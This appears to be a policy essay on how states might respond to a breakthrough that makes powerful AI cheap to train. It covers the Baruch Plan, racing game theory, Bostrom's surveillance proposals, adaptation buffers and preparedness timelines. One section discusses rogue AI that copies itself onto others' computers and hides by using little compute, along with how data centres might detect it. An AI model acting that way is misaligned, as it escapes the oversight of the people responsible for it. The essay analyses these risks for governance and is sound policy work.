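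Supporters of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and could also use them to help with the research. Cheap training strengthens this argument, since a safety team could repeat a 32-chip run 100 times for about $14 million. But the team would need time to learn from the results. A state with a three-year lead could use much of it for this work, while a state with a three-month lead might have to choose between testing its system and staying ahead.

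### Who would control it at home?

Even an AI system that obeyed every order would give great power to whoever gave the orders. Rulers normally depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with millions of capable AI workers would need fewer of these people. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove.

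A small project would also be easier to hide from the rest of the government. The Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of American national income, so many people had to know that something large was going on. An agency could pay for a $140,000 training run out of its ordinary budget, and perhaps only five people would know what the system could do. The longer the system stayed secret, the more time a small group would have to entrench itself. To prevent abuse, legislators and judges would have to know that the system existed, and officials from more than one institution would have to approve its most dangerous uses.

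### Keeping quiet and building nothing

Announcing the discovery would encourage others to look for the method. If the state kept the discovery secret, it would avoid this and have time to study the risks before anyone had a dangerous system. But the state would need control over everyone who knew the method, and a company that had found it would have to give up the profits.

A state that keeps the breakthrough secret and doesn't use it can't stop others from discovering it, as American researchers independently discovered an encryption method that GCHQ had kept secret. A new leader could also order a training run on taking office, and a rival who learned of the secret would probably assume that the state had already built something. Secrecy is most useful if the state uses the time to do safety research and prepare an offer to other states.

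### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar choice over atomic weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate controls on the technology. That September two of Roosevelt's senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science but keep the manufacturing and military details secret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later.

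In March 1946 American experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They concluded that a ban enforced only by inspection and "police-like methods" could not provide security (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*). They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

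Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as a negotiator, presented a tougher version to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and share its knowledge with the authority, but only once the controls were working. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) also demanded swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch explained that if only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, the sight of anyone else running one would be an "unambiguous danger signal."

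Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before it had much assurance about the Soviet programme.

The order of the steps also explains much of the Soviet objection to Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union would first have had to let the authority survey its uranium. The United States could then have left the plan, keeping the survey results and all its bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could also have used inspections to choose targets, and Soviet officials expected Americans to dominate the authority.

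Stalin had other reasons to refuse. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

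The American offer was not wholehearted either. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. American officials wanted the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe, and many wrongly expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. It might have succeeded if the two countries had been equally strong or had clashed less in Europe and Asia, but a single case is not enough to test this.

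### Offering a secret that nobody can inspect

A training method that needs little compute would be easier to offer in some ways than the disposal of bombs that Baruch proposed. The holder could share the method and keep its own copy, and a rival could accept without first revealing its mines or military sites. If the secret was likely to last only a year, the holder would give up only the rest of that year's lead by sharing it.

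Keeping the agreement would be much harder. No authority can own an idea that people already know, as Baruch's could have owned uranium, and a secret team could use 32 ordinary chips without giving any danger signal. The United States could also have released its knowledge in stages, because a country that knew how a bomb worked still had to make the material for it, whereas a short piece of working code would give a rival almost everything at once.

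The state with the breakthrough would also struggle to prove what it was offering. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge the value of information until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. The state could let a rival test its finished model, which would prove the model's abilities but not how little compute it took to train. Even if the rival's inspectors watched a 90-day training run, they would have to check that nobody had brought in a model trained elsewhere.

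The offer would therefore be easier to make than Baruch's, but the agreement would be harder to enforce. The holder would do better to offer something it could deliver in stages and withdraw, such as access to a model or to large data centres. It could withhold the method until its partners had working controls.

### A joint project

Some proposals would bring AI development into one international laboratory. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else.

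A joint project would reduce the fear that one country would dominate the others. It would also let members pool safety research and give several governments a say over how to use the system. Members would need to agree on who could give the system orders and what would happen if the project broke up. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that policymakers have shown less interest in a joint laboratory than in an American project to win the race.

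*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI controls, attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the history to AI, suggests that limited, targeted controls may be more practical than one powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with weaker powers than the Baruch Plan proposed, is an example.

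If training took little compute, a member of a joint project could learn the method and continue alone. Members would be more likely to stay if the project controlled something they could not easily copy, such as the largest data centres. If the founders had only three months, they could agree on little more than a meeting and a temporary limit on their own largest runs.

### Benefits in exchange for restraint

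The leading state could keep the system on its own computers and let other countries use it for medicine, science and business if they promised not to build their own. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and keep access to peaceful nuclear technology.

This approach gives partners something useful before they have to trust the holder with their security. The holder needs enough chips to serve them and must convincingly promise not to cut them off in an unrelated dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that enforcement must penalize cheating, for instance through severe economic sanctions. That would first require a way to detect cheating.

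Peaceful technology can also help a country cheat. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Access to a model could similarly help outsiders work out how its developer trained it, and shorten the lead to months. Once partners had the method, they would value access only if the holder could offer many more copies or a stronger system than they could run themselves. The United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, could make that offer for longer than a country with few chips.

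### Using the lead only for defence

A state could use its system to find and repair software flaws, design vaccines and strengthen power grids. This would protect it against whoever developed such a system next, without needing any rival to cooperate.

Time would limit what the leading state could achieve. Developers can quickly fix web browsers and other software that updates often, but power and water systems may run with known flaws for years or decades, and some electrical transformers take years to replace. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about relying on defence, because some technologies, especially biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

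Rivals might not believe that the leading state's purpose was defensive. A system that finds flaws in one country's software can find the same flaws abroad, and a missile shield could let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. The leading state could reassure others by publishing fixes for widely used software, which would help everyone. But publishing many fixes at once would suggest that it had a powerful new system.

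### A game between two states

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use small tables of scores to compare racing with restraint, and assume that each state can race. Here, a state with the method does not know whether its rival also has it. Suppose the state scores 3 if neither side builds, and 0 if it holds back while its rival builds. The table shows how sure it must be that its rival is building before it does better by building too:

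| Score for building alone | Score if both build | Build if the chance that the rival is building is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Anything, even zero |
| 3 | 1 | Above zero |
| 2 | 1 | Above 50% |
| 1 | 1 | Above 67% |
| 2 | 0 | Never |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the scores in the top row to represent the case for racing. The scores in the next row account for the dangers and for their doubt that the winner would dominate. In that row, building alone is no better than mutual restraint, but even a slight suspicion that the rival will build would tip a state towards building. Against this, they argue that the scores leave out how racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that a fearful government could start a race that nobody had planned. They also stress that the order of the scores matters more than the exact numbers.

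The lower rows describe a state that would rather both states held back than build alone, because it might lose control of a hurried system. With the scores 2 and 1, it should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be building. That probability is the chance that the rival has the method multiplied by the chance that it would build if it did. If the first chance is 30%, the state should hold back even if it is certain that a rival with the method would build. If it is 70%, the state should build if it thinks the second chance is 90%, but not if it thinks it is 50%. When both states have the method and are suspicious enough to build, each may do so only because it expects the other to.

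The leading state would also grow more suspicious over time that a rival had the method. If others would take an average of 14 months to obtain it, the chance that a rival had it would pass 50% after about ten months. A state that had held back from building powerful AI would then go ahead if it expected any rival with the method to do so. Perfect security against leaks would raise the average to 36 months and delay this point to about two years.

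A state without the method could not prove that it lacked it, so its rival might race against a programme that did not exist. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but the German programme did not get far. Announcing a breakthrough could make the race worse, since the rival would then know that its opponent could build powerful AI. To reassure the rival, the announcement would have to come with evidence of restraint.

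Each state could let the other monitor its largest data centres, though neither could check every group of 32 chips. A rival that cheated on a small scale would then gain less, and the state that had held back would lose less. If monitoring raised the restrained state's score from 0 to 0.5 when its rival built, that state should hold back until it was 67% sure that its rival was building, up from 50% without monitoring.

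## What remains if the method spreads?

Once thousands of groups can train a powerful system, a government can no longer decide who has one. It can still try to catch people who are preparing to do harm, which would mean watching everyone much more closely, or it can make harm harder to cause and easier to recover from.

### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for close surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

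In Bostrom's main example, Leo Szilard finds a way to make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the unemployed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out and tell others. The police could confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would hide theirs first. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance.

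His vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
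- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

A cheap training method is a less direct danger than an easy bomb, because the trained system does no harm until someone misuses it or loses control of it. The danger also depends heavily on how many people use the system. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. At exactly one in a million, a random group of 10,000 users would have a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10 million would include about ten. A method that needs 32 chips might be much less dangerous than one that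 needs a gaming card, because fewer people could use it. But people who want to cause destruction would seek the system out, so its users would not be a random group.

### Four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Governments could restrict dangerous technology, change what people want, use policing to stop them before they act, or build much stronger global governance.

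He doesn't think halting all research is realistic, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Once a training method has spread, governments can no longer slow its discovery, but they can still fund protection against it.

Changing people's motives would help little. Nobody knows how many destructive people a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people would then prevent the catastrophe only if the number needed lay between the old total and the new one, which has about a 7.5% chance of being true. Bostrom estimates that halving them would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

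That leaves policing and global governance. To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since one that refused could shelter attackers, so Bostrom thinks the world would also need an authority able to overrule individual states.

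Such tags would work better against bombs than against AI. They could record a person typing a command, but the training run it starts then continues unattended for weeks. The software would also have to tell a dangerous program from millions of ordinary ones.

Bostrom lists serious drawbacks. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its beliefs on everyone, and people who felt they were constantly being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

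He doubts, however, that governments could wait for proof of the danger. Building such a system would take many years, while a destructive recipe might spread within hours or days. He suggests that states could build the capacity early and leave most of it unused, though he concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

### The price of watching everyone

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously enough to question whether scientists should always explore and publish freely. But he is very reluctant to accept ubiquitous surveillance, given the history of the Stasi and the KGB. He suspects there are other solutions but does not say what they are.

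He also asks whether surveillance could protect liberty. He imagines a system, which he has not designed, with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. Existing systems usually have little outside oversight and no competition, and they rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, so he thinks they could be much improved. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

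The risk of permanent tyranny is the most serious objection, because the surveillance would have to last as long as the danger did. If an abusive group had a 1% chance of capturing the system each year, it would have a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years. A 1% yearly chance of devastation would accumulate at the same rate. But survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, whereas a worldwide regime with total surveillance might never fall. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger if the technology could cause human extinction than if it could cause only the lesser disaster that his definition includes.

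Nuclear weapons have been hard to control even though they require a scarce material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling them has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that the controls have been partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Governments trying to contain a cheap training method would have no such material to guard.

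### Using the time before it spreads

Nielsen also argues that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. A germ causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot cope with it, and fire does less damage where there are fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. A society could therefore become less vulnerable by changing the surroundings, and this favours a less intrusive approach.

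*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If terrorists planned to use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would include agreements between countries to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence would include finding and fixing the grid's software flaws first. Remedy would include backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid. The measures complement each other because a city with good backups can survive an attack that its defences miss.

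Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot for long restrict a fixed AI ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, because that ability keeps getting cheaper to develop. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to check the traces in ordinary soil.

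Toner proposes treating the time between when a dangerous AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use that time to build AI tools for defenders, stockpile masks, detect outbreaks sooner, and help power and water companies improve their security. She suggests lengthening the buffer with temporary limits on access and better forecasts of what is coming. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology and offers her list as a sketch.

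A sudden breakthrough would shorten the buffer. With ordinary progress, a thousandfold fall in the compute needed might take about six years. After a breakthrough, defenders would have only the discoverer's lead plus the time the method took to spread. If the discoverer kept quiet, defenders would not know that the buffer had begun. If the method were published openly, they might have only the few months others needed to train a system.

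### Controls at the point of harm

Barnett thinks a dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult to contain once it exists. But an AI system can rarely cause serious harm by itself. Its user usually also needs something that others can often control, such as a laboratory, a bank account or a badly protected computer.

Screening DNA orders is the clearest example. Biologists often order custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse or query suspicious orders. Screening works however the customer designed the sequence, and whether the AI that helped took 32,000 chips to train or one. Bostrom would go further and stop laboratories from buying their own DNA-making machines, so that everyone would have to use a few closely monitored providers.

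Other threats have weaker controls of this kind, and some have almost none:

| Threat | What the user needs besides AI | Who could stop it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered germ | DNA and laboratory supplies | DNA companies and laboratories | Companies that don't screen, and DNA-making machines |
| Cyberattack | A target with an unfixed flaw | Software makers and the target's owner | Old equipment that owners rarely update |
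| Fraud | A way to receive money | Banks and payment companies | Fast transfers abroad |
| Election manipulation | Accounts and an audience | Social media companies | Checks that also restrict honest speech |
| Repression by a government | Nothing it lacks | Courts, if they are independent | The government may control the courts |
| An AI acting on its own | Computers to run on | Cloud companies and computer owners | Privately owned machines |
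| Further AI research | Chips and electricity | Almost nobody | The work looks like ordinary computing |

The first four rows describe crimes that existed before AI, so police, regulators and companies already have some experience with them. That makes these controls much less intrusive than watching everyone. They also leave people free to use AI for other purposes, which restrictions on the systems themselves often do not.

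### How fast do defences spread?

A software fix can be available long before everyone has installed it. Microsoft released an update for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack exploited that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, after fixes became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using.

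AI greatly speeds up writing software fixes. Bernardi and colleagues cite a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA as an example of preparing early. In the August 2025 final, the AI systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. But a hospital must still test an update and find a time to switch off its machines to install it.

DNA screening has moved slowly for political reasons. President Biden ordered officials to create screening rules in October 2023. In May 2025 President Trump told them to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Technical work has gone better. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned toxins could evade some companies' screening software. The software makers then updated their products, which still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

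These cases predate the newest AI systems, which may also help owners install fixes faster. The cases suggest that a six-month buffer is long enough to repair most software that receives regular updates, but too short to replace old equipment or pass a law. Bernardi and colleagues add that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

Funding for safety is another obstacle. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. For example, a power company that improves its security also protects hospitals that pay it nothing extra. He suggests considering a tax on AI companies for the harm their products cause, which would give them a financial reason to prevent it.

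### Do more chips buy protection?

The largest companies would benefit from the method too, so their systems might stay better than an attacker's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that even if further improvements stopped making systems more useful, these companies could still protect others by running more or faster copies.

Suppose 10,000 groups have 32 chips each, or 320,000 in total, and OpenAI has the 1.7 million it had at the end of 2025. If everyone searched the same program for flaws equally well per chip, OpenAI would find any given flaw first about 84% of the time. If only one group in 100 was hostile, OpenAI would beat the hostile groups to a given flaw 99.8% of the time. But in a program with 100 flaws, the hostile groups would still have about a one in six chance of finding at least one before OpenAI did. OpenAI would also have to devote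 all its chips to the search and get every fix installed, because an attacker needs only one flaw in one neglected system.

A small advantage in ability may matter more in a contest than in ordinary work, just as a slightly faster runner wins most races. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts that large and small developers' systems will become more alike, except perhaps in adversarial settings, where a competitor wins by finding situations its opponent has not met. A small advantage could therefore favour defenders with more compute, although attackers choose where to strike.

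In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin imagines "sentinel" AIs that watch the internet and stop dangerous activity as it begins. Heim is somewhat hopeful, because the defenders would probably have better systems and most people don't want to cause terrible harm. But the attacking and defending systems might act within millionths of a second, too fast for any person to approve a decision. Both men find this more terrifying than reassuring. Sentinels would also require broad surveillance of computer networks, with some of the same dangers as Bostrom's tags.

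Extra copies of an AI help least where thinking is only a small part of the work. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. A million AI scientists could have saved at most two days on the design. They might shorten testing and manufacturing, but people's bodies would still need time to respond to the vaccine. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* similarly warns that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. It concludes that the spread of AI may pose an unacceptable risk in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

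The best biological defences are therefore those that don't depend on knowing the germ in advance. Masks, air-cleaning equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses would help against a new germ. Governments would have to buy them before an attack, and Toner doesn't think any such plan is certain to work in time. She also thinks the outlook would be poor if several new threats arrived within a few years.

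### When the AI is the danger

Most of these defences assume that a person is misusing an obedient system, but a developer might instead lose control of its system. Widespread access would make this more likely, because preventing it would require every group to be careful. If each of 1,000 groups had an independent 0.1% chance of losing control in a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Most such failures might be minor, but even a well-meaning group could cause a serious one.

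Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and requiring human approval. These rules would help if companies and governments were slowly handing over too much authority to AI, but they would do little about a system that copied itself onto other people's computers.

Heim thinks data centres could often detect such copies. Operators try to keep at least 80% of their capacity in use, so an intruder would slow down other customers' work and somebody would notice. But he recalls that criminals who secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers learned to take only 20% of each machine's power. Byrnes estimates that a human-level copy would need a fiftieth of an H100, which would be even harder to notice. Heim would like every data centre to have an emergency off switch, but that would not stop copies running on home computers. RAND has studied more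 extreme measures against a rogue AI, including shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics.

Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for adaptation, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Defenders might also be unable to trust their own AI systems. If those systems were trained with the same new method, they could have the same faults as the one the defenders were trying to stop.

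## Which measures would have to exist before the discovery?

A government that learned of a way to train powerful AI with far less compute could issue an emergency order within days, but the method would probably spread before governments could negotiate a treaty or add controls to the world's chips. Those slower measures would help only if governments had started on them before the discovery.

### Set-up times

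A measure protects the discoverer's lead only if it is working before anyone else has the method. The government therefore has the length of the lead, minus the time it takes to find out about the discovery. If a company's lead lasted six months and officials heard about the discovery after three, roughly the delay in Australia's case, they would have three months left. With a two-year lead, they would have 21 months.

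Nobody would know in advance how long the secret would last. The last column of this table uses the earlier example of a method that a company keeps private for 14 months on average, with the same chance of getting out each month. It assumes that officials start from nothing three months after the discovery.

| Measure | Precedent or plan | Time to set up | Chance that it is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
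| Emergency order | US chip export rule, announced 16 November 2026, in force 19 November | 3 days | 80% |
| Hotline between rivals | Washington–Moscow line, agreed June 1963, working that August | 10 weeks | 68% |
| Register of chip clusters | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 120 days, untested | 61% |
| Short law | California's SB 53, introduced January 2025, in force January 2026 | 1 year | 34% |
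| Paid whistleblower scheme | US financial rewards, law passed July 2010, rules in force August 2011 | 13 months | 33% |
| Secure enclosures for existing chips | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart | Up to 2 years to design and test | 15% |
| Long, complicated law | EU AI Act, proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | Over 3 years | 5% |
| Treaty on nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, first drafts 1965, signed 1968, in force 1970 | 4.5 years | 2% |
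| Controls in most new chips | Estimate cited by Ansari | 5.5 to 8 years | Under 1% |
| Treaty with inspection of private industry | Chemical Weapons Convention, talks from 1980, signed 1993, in force 1997 | 17 years | Almost zero |

Some of these times are too short. The three days for the export rule leave out the drafting and the arguments before it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained a week earlier about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting chip exports. The two years for enclosures leave out installing them. A late measure can still help, though, because the first rival to get the method might also keep it secret.

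Governments can move much faster when they have prepared. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within six days of its introduction, partly because officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. After years of discussing a test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in July 1963 to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it took effect that October. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A secret 32-chip training run would be more like an underground test than one in the atmosphere, because it would be hard to detect without inspections.

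Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if the host country let them in, but the vast majority of the methods in their study need years of research first. Inspectors' access can make up for missing technology only if the governments already have an agreement.

### The option Barnett wants to keep open

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett published in August 2026, is the most detailed account of how governments could lose options by delaying. Barnett does not call for a halt to AI development now, but asks whether governments could still stop it if they came to believe that continuing it posed unacceptable risks.

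Barnett assumes a plan based on the draft treaty, with its limits on training runs, unmonitored clusters and research. People could keep using today's models because he does not consider any of them "catastrophically dangerous". He uses that term for a model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

He describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

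| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Developers evading chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | None | None |
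| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes such as a US–China war | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are his own judgements, and they follow a fairly clear pattern. A new government can reverse a policy on inspections, but nobody can withdraw an idea or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Barnett also maps how one failure leads to another. If research restrictions fail, someone may find a new paradigm, which may lead directly to a dangerous model. States then become more likely to refuse inspections, because inspectors would have to look at much more. With today's methods, these steps might take years. If training needed only 32 chips, a single team could go from the new paradigm to a dangerous model in 90 days.

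He warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore recommends acting before the signals are clearer.

### His five recommendations after a breakthrough

Barnett wants governments to track existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, track what AI systems can do, and talk to one another. None of these measures would reduce the chance of a discovery that lets powerful AI be trained with little compute. He thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, but he doesn't recommend imposing them now.

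Tracking capabilities, for example through reporting duties and resident inspectors, would keep most of its value after a breakthrough if the law also covered small training runs.

Diplomacy would also remain useful, though some of the information states exchange would lose its value. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. A list of data centres would still show roughly how many copies of a system a rival could run, but not whether the rival had trained one. Information about capabilities would be more useful, but a state that had made the breakthrough would have a strong motive to withhold it.

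Barnett suggests that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies. This would probably be the most useful hardware measure after a thousandfold saving. Fewer groups would own 32 chips, and a cloud company could close an account as soon as officials knew what to look for. This policy would take years to have much effect, because small owners already hold millions of chips, and it would leave university departments dependent on a few large suppliers.

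The other hardware measures would mainly restrain those who own the most hardware. If powerful AI could be trained on one gaming card, these measures would not stop people from training it at home, and reporting duties might catch only the first discoverer.

### A rehearsal with encryption

In late 2026 the US government had to handle a dangerous discovery made with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

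The private reporting seems to have worked better than the public warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. On Monday Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate upgrade, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day it joined two other government offices in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged and shares in security companies soared. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, but wouldn't say which companies had made it.

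The government could tell people what to do because a remedy already existed. In 2016 the US standards agency began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and in August 2024 it issued three standards, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. The companies say these standards don't share the weaknesses they found. Even so, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), issued before the December warnings, gave federal agencies 120 days to write their plans and until the end of 2030 to reduce the risk as far as feasible.

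A cheap training method would be harder to handle. Governments would have no replacement standard to recommend, and a public warning would help others find the method. The two companies were also large, already in contact with officials and willing to cooperate, which a start-up or a foreign laboratory might not be.

### American preparations in December 2026

The White House accord of 29 September is the main agreement between the US government and the leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering giving it legal force.

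The companies have only begun to carry out the accord. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to set up minimum internal controls and hold the first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). An auditor might notice a model that had taken suspiciously little compute to train. But the published milestones concern the safety and behaviour of models, and none requires a company to report a cheaper way of training.

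Government evaluators see some models before release. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to their most advanced models, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). President Trump put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, and the final order imposes no licensing (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Evaluators could use the 30 days to look for an unexplained jump in ability if the developer also told them how much compute it had used. If a company kept its model for internal use, there would be no release date to set the 30-day period.

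The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for an emergency plan. Trump set it up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Clayton must develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. In November the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). No plan for a sudden scientific discovery appears to be public. Officials may have a secret one, but companies and universities would not know what they were expected to do under it.

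### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, though their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still left unclear who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

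It isn't clear that a discovery would count as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. A state that had found a cheap training method and wanted to reassure its rival would need to use the channel before anything had gone wrong.

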